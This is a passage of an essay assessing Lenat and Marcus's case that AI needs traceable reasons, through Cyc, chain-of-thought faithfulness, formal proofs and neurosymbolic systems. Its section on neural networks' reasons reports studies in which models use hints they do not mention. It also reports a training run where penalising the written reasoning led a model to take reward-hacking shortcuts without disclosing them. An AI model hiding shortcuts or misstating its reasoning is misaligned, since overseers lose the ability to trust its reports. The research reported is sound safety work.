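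Customers can use Cyc's reasons to check individual decisions, but those reasons are a poor guide to how often Cyc's rules are wrong, because customers see only the rules that their own questions bring up. An outside auditor would need to choose the questions, including ones designed to make Cyc fail, and search the knowledge base for exceptions that Cyc had missed. Cycorp would have to grant that access and could reasonably ask the auditor to keep its rules confidential, in which case other researchers would have to trust the auditor.

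Project Halo avoided much of this. Vulcan ran the systems itself, on questions the teams had not seen, and then published the systems, the exam and the professors' marks and comments, so anyone could check why Cycorp had lost points. No comparable public resource has replaced Cyc for researchers who want to study a large body of common-sense knowledge directly. *A community‐driven vision for a new knowledge resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and Bennett, 2025) describes the lack of verifiable, general-purpose and widely available knowledge sources as a critical deficiency in AI.

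## The argument that Cyc deserves more trust than neural networks

Lenat's case for trusting Cyc rested more on a comparison with neural networks than on tests like these. In *Why “AI” is Only Half the Answer*, Lenat (2018) told an online audience of petroleum engineers that AI has two sources of power, statistics and logic, and that everyone else was concentrating on statistics. The first problem of machine learning listed on his slides is "No explanations". Others include mistakes that no human would make and the need for large amounts of data.

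One of Lenat's examples is a student who solves 11x = 44 and gets 213 instead of 4. Two habits explain this seemingly random error. The student removes the 11 by subtracting it instead of dividing by it, and always borrows when subtracting in columns. To work out 44 − 11, the student borrows a ten, takes 1 from 14 and writes 13, then takes 1 from the remaining 3 tens and writes 2 in front. According to Lenat, Cyc predicted that some students would answer 213, and some did. A teacher who knows the reason can correct both habits, which would be hard to do knowing only that 213 is a common wrong answer.

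Lenat proposed using statistical programs alongside Cyc. The programs would find patterns, and Cyc would look for a causal explanation for each one, as in the project on genetic mutations. If Cyc found no explanation, it would reject the pattern. This is risky, because Cyc may just lack the knowledge it needs to explain the pattern.

By 2023, chatbots had made the comparison more urgent. In a tribute to Lenat, Marcus recalls that the two had drafted nearly 40,000 words on the lessons of Cyc when Lenat fell ill. Lenat then wrote a shorter paper, which Marcus helped polish and which came out a month before Lenat died. It lists 16 abilities that a general AI should have if people are to trust it where errors have serious consequences. The first is explanation. A user should be able to keep asking "Why is that?" and get increasingly basic knowledge in reply, until the answers reach first principles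 or accepted facts. Every fact and rule along the way should have a known source. In the example of the smiling parent, the questions would lead back to "people love their children" and finally to the name of whoever entered that rule.

The argument built on this standard has three steps:

1. People should trust an AI with costly decisions only if it can give reasons that they can trace to their sources.
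2. Neural networks cannot give such reasons.
3. A trustworthy general AI therefore has to combine neural networks with a reasoning system like Cyc.

### Do costly decisions need traceable reasons?

People often trust things because they have worked before. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. Lenat and Marcus concede that their standard is higher than the one people usually apply to each other, although science and important decisions about health or money demand it. In a footnote, they add that calculators and calendar apps lack almost all of the 16 abilities but are still useful, because people understand what to trust them with.

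The footnote also points to their best reply. A calculator's past record is a good guide to its next sum because it does one narrow job, but a general AI gets questions unlike any it has handled before, and its record may not carry over to them. One example, from Lenat's 2018 talk, is Cyc's arguments about who bombed trains in Madrid in March 2004. The Basque group ETA was the obvious suspect because it had carried out 75% of the terrorist attacks in Spain over the previous 30 years. But ETA usually gave a warning before attacks likely to kill many civilians, and this time there was none. It also denied responsibility, and it had never been known to do so falsely. The attackers were in fact Islamist militants. The example doesn't test Cyc, because Lenat's slides list the arguments without a verdict and he chose the case long after the answer was known. But it does show how seeing the reasons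 can help a reader notice that a case is unusual.

Reasons offer this protection only if people use them to catch mistakes, and experiments on this give mixed results. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with help from a language model. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, both right and wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reports that longer explanations raised people's confidence in the answers even when the answers were no more accurate.

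Explanations that make an AI's answers easy to check can help people catch its mistakes. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) gave people mazes and an AI helper that was sometimes wrong. On hard mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation saved them much of the work of checking.

None of these experiments used Cyc. If the results carry over, the most useful part of a Cyc explanation may be its provenance, and the 16-page explanations in Project Halo could have made readers more confident without making them better at finding errors. The first step of the argument therefore needs the qualification that traceable reasons are worth demanding when a system has little track record and someone has the time and knowledge to check them. Elsewhere, a good record on similar cases may be the better guide.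 Cycorp has published little of either kind of evidence.

### Can neural networks give their reasons?

When Lenat and Marcus published their paper, chatbots usually answered at once and made up an explanation when asked for one. Many models from 2025 and 2026 write out their reasoning before they answer. This text can affect the answer, because a language model chooses each new word based on all the words before it. But the model may also use information it never writes down.

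Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, measured how often this happens. They asked models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note giving a supposed answer. If a model switched to the answer in the hint, the hint had very probably caused the switch, so a faithful account would mention it. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in about 39%.

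Training can make this worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts, or ways to get a high score without doing the task as intended, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

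Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking while it grew. In a similar run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The run with the penalty was small and not part of any model that Google released. Even at the end, the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts, so written reasoning is still useful for finding misconduct, although it can't serve as a complete record.

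Researchers can also look inside the network. Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They replaced parts of the network with an approximation made of more readable components, mapped how those components influenced each other, and checked the map by changing components and observing the output. One set of components estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, which is a correct way to add but not the process the researchers had found.

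The researchers also asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Components for "Texas" became active before it answered "Austin", and when the researchers swapped in components for California, it answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model had combined two facts, much as Cyc would. But the method gave a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those accounts left out part of the computation.

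Another approach is to extract rules that imitate a network. d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, explains that researchers judge such rules by their fidelity, or how closely they match the network. If the rules gave the same output as the network in 95 of 100 cases, one could call their fidelity 95%, but the network might have reached those outputs in a different way. d'Avila Garcez thinks that extracting knowledge from a whole large language model may be impossible because of its size, and suggests working on small parts of a network during training.

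It is therefore too strong to say that a neural network cannot give its real reasons. Researchers can recover some of them, and models' explanations often include some of them, but a user usually cannot tell whether a given explanation is complete. Cyc has an advantage here because its inference engine builds a justification from the items it used, although some of those items stand for code that the reader cannot see.

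### Proofs that a program can check

An explanation can be faithful and still support a wrong answer, as the car with measles showed. It is also possible to verify an answer without a faithful explanation of how it was found. If a neural network writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a separate program called a proof checker can test whether every line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so nobody has to trust the network.

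*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a project in which Anthropic's model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. People have seldom written such proofs by hand because they take so much work. Proving the core of the seL4 operating system correct, for example, took 20 person-years.

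This is a serious problem for the argument from explanation. The network is still opaque, but its results have stronger support than almost anything in Cyc, where most premises are only true by default. A user in such a case needs evidence that the answer is right, and the proof provides it without explaining the network's reasoning.

But a proof covers only the statement written in formal language. One of Anthropic's examples is a proof about test programs built from a library for a type of computer chip. It shows that the programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, provided that they run as a single sequence of steps. It doesn't cover larger inputs or show that the programs give the right output. Someone also has to check that the formal statement matches what the users care about.

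Proofs are also of little use for many of the questions Lenat had in mind. No one can prove that a parent is smiling or that a particular group bombed a train, because the rules that connect the evidence to the answer have exceptions. An Amazon scientist writing in Fortune (2025) recommends automated checking for areas people can define precisely, such as computer code, company policies and tax law. A program can check whether an expense claim breaks a written rule, but it is harder to check a rule that expenses must be "reasonable".

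### Does trustworthy AI need both?

Lenat and Marcus suggest several ways to combine Cyc with language models, rather than replacing the models with Cyc. They admit that Cyc's knowledge is often not broad enough, that its English is worse than a chatbot's, and that it is often too slow.

The simplest way to combine Cyc with a language model is to use Cyc as a checker. The language model could also check Cyc, with each system trying to explain why the other's answer might be false. A user might doubt a language model's claim if Cyc can find no argument for it, and doubt Cyc's conclusion if nothing like it appears in human writing. *Enhancing Large Language Models through Neuro-Symbolic Integration and Ontological Reasoning* (2025) describes a similar design, in which a logical reasoner tests a language model's output against a formal description of the subject.

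A checker of this sort works well when its knowledge contradicts a false answer. If a chatbot said that Lincoln attended a meeting two months after his assassination, Cyc could reject the answer because he was dead. But if a chatbot cited an invented, plausible article in a real medical journal, Cyc's common-sense knowledge probably wouldn't contradict it, and someone would have to look the article up. Cyc's failure to find an argument for a claim is also weak evidence that the claim is false, since a true claim may depend on facts that nobody has entered.

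Lenat and Marcus suggest that Cyc could also generate millions or billions of statements too obvious for people to write down, such as that cats can breathe, to train language models. It could filter falsehoods out of other training text as well. However, a faulty rule would produce false statements on the same scale. Training on Cyc's conclusions might make a model's answers more accurate, but the answers would not be traceable. The model would not gain Cyc's justifications, because training would turn the statements into adjustments to its weights, like any other text.

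Their proposal closest to the original claim is to have Cyc explain a language model's answers. They cite the work on mutations, where Cyc found causal chains much faster when it already had a correlation to explain. Such a chain can be good evidence that an answer is true, but it doesn't faithfully explain why the model gave that answer, because Cyc would build its own argument afterward. If the model had relied on a misleading hint, Cyc could still find reasonable arguments for the same answer, and a user might never learn about the hint.

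Even if the first two steps of the argument held without exception, they would show only that a language model needs some outside check. In mathematics and software, a proof checker can do this, and it contains no common-sense knowledge. Wolfram, in *Logic, Math and AI*, calls Cyc a "magnificent experiment" but thinks it showed the need for frameworks beyond logic alone. Marcus himself writes in his tribute that Cyc will not be a drop-in replacement for language models and that the field will need a different path to common sense. The case for a system like Cyc is strongest for everyday questions, where no one can write a full proof but a broad store of rules might catch an absurd answer.

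### A good answer to the wrong question

Most of these proposals need something to translate between English and CycL. Lenat and Marcus report what happened when someone asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to put a question into CycL. The question was whether "you" had touched a blue object in the French capital on a certain day in September 2022. The result looked almost right at first and amazed the Cyc team. But its last line was:

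`(touched ?object ?date)`

In this version, the date touches the blue object, and nothing in the formula stands for "you". Several other terms were also wrong.

Suppose Cyc accepted the formula and interpreted it literally. It could reason that a date is not a physical thing and that only physical things can touch objects, so the answer is no. Every step would be sound, and every rule could have a source. But the user may well have touched a blue vase in Paris that day, in which case the answer would be false. The error would have occurred before the reasoning began, so a record of the reasoning would reveal it only if the record included the question as Cyc received it and the user read that part.

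GPT-3 is several generations old, and the example says little about how well current models write CycL. People make similar mistakes, too. One of Lenat's slides from 2018 says in English that people smile when they become happy, but the formula for this rule has a two-way arrow:

`(happy h) ⇔ (smiling h)`

This also means that everyone who smiles is happy, but many people smile in wedding photographs without being happy. The mistake doesn't affect Lenat's example, which uses the rule in only one direction.

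Lenat and Marcus propose improving the translations by having a language model translate the English versions of Cyc's assertions back into CycL. Programmers could then correct the model by comparing its results with the originals. This would provide a huge number of exercises with known answers, but they would all be in Cyc's stilted English, so a model could do well on them and still misread what a customer types.

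*ABDA-NL* (2026) describes a system that lets the user check for such errors. Its language model turns a plain-English fact or rule into a formal statement, which the user sees before the system applies it. A symbolic program, rather than the language model, then works out which arguments succeed. The language model explains the outcome in fluent English, quoting the case documents. But the user has to understand the formal statement well enough to notice, for example, that it has a date touching a vase.

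### Systems that combine the two

Attempts to combine neural networks with readable proofs began before the current chatbots. In *Braid*, Kalyanpur, Breloff and colleagues (2020) considered systems like Cyc transparent but brittle, because their rules apply only when terms match exactly. In one of their examples, a children's story says that Zoey "puts" a plant near a window, and the question is why she "places" it there. An exact matcher would not connect the two words. Braid uses a neural network to match them by their meaning in context, and might give the match a score of 0.9. The reader can see the match and its score in the proof but not why the network produced that score, so the explanation itself is partly opaque.

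In *Integrating Symbolic Natural Language Understanding and Language Models for Word Sense*, Zhao and Forbus (2025) tested a newer system at Northwestern University that combines symbolic language understanding with language models. It uses NextKB, a knowledge base that grew out of OpenCyc. NextKB contains more than 700,000 facts and 3,000 rules, according to *Knowledge Management in the Companion Cognitive Architecture* (2024), and is far smaller than Cyc.

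Before the system can reason about a sentence, it has to determine what each word means. For "The traffic light turned yellow", the symbolic part finds 18 possible meanings of "turn", puts each into rough English, and has Microsoft's Phi-4 language model pick one by number. If the chosen meaning were that one thing had become another, the system could later conclude that the traffic light no longer existed. Once Phi-4 has chosen, a truth maintenance system rules out readings that conflict with the choice.

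Zhao and Forbus tried this on 50 sentences with 114 ambiguous words, and the system chose the right detailed meaning for 82.5% of them. Their comparison method got 20.2%, but it was easy to beat because it used an older neural network to find the general category and then picked a meaning within that category at random. The test was also small, and one of the researchers decided which answers were correct. If errors were independent, the system would get both words right in about 68% of sentences with two ambiguous words.

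In one mistake, Phi-4 chose the computer-screen meaning of "window" for the sentence "The vandals threw a rock at the window". A person reading the system's output could spot this immediately because the chosen meaning is named `ComputerDisplayWindow`. Zhao and Forbus suggest adding a step to catch such errors, and the common-sense rules that Lenat spent his career collecting would be well suited to it.
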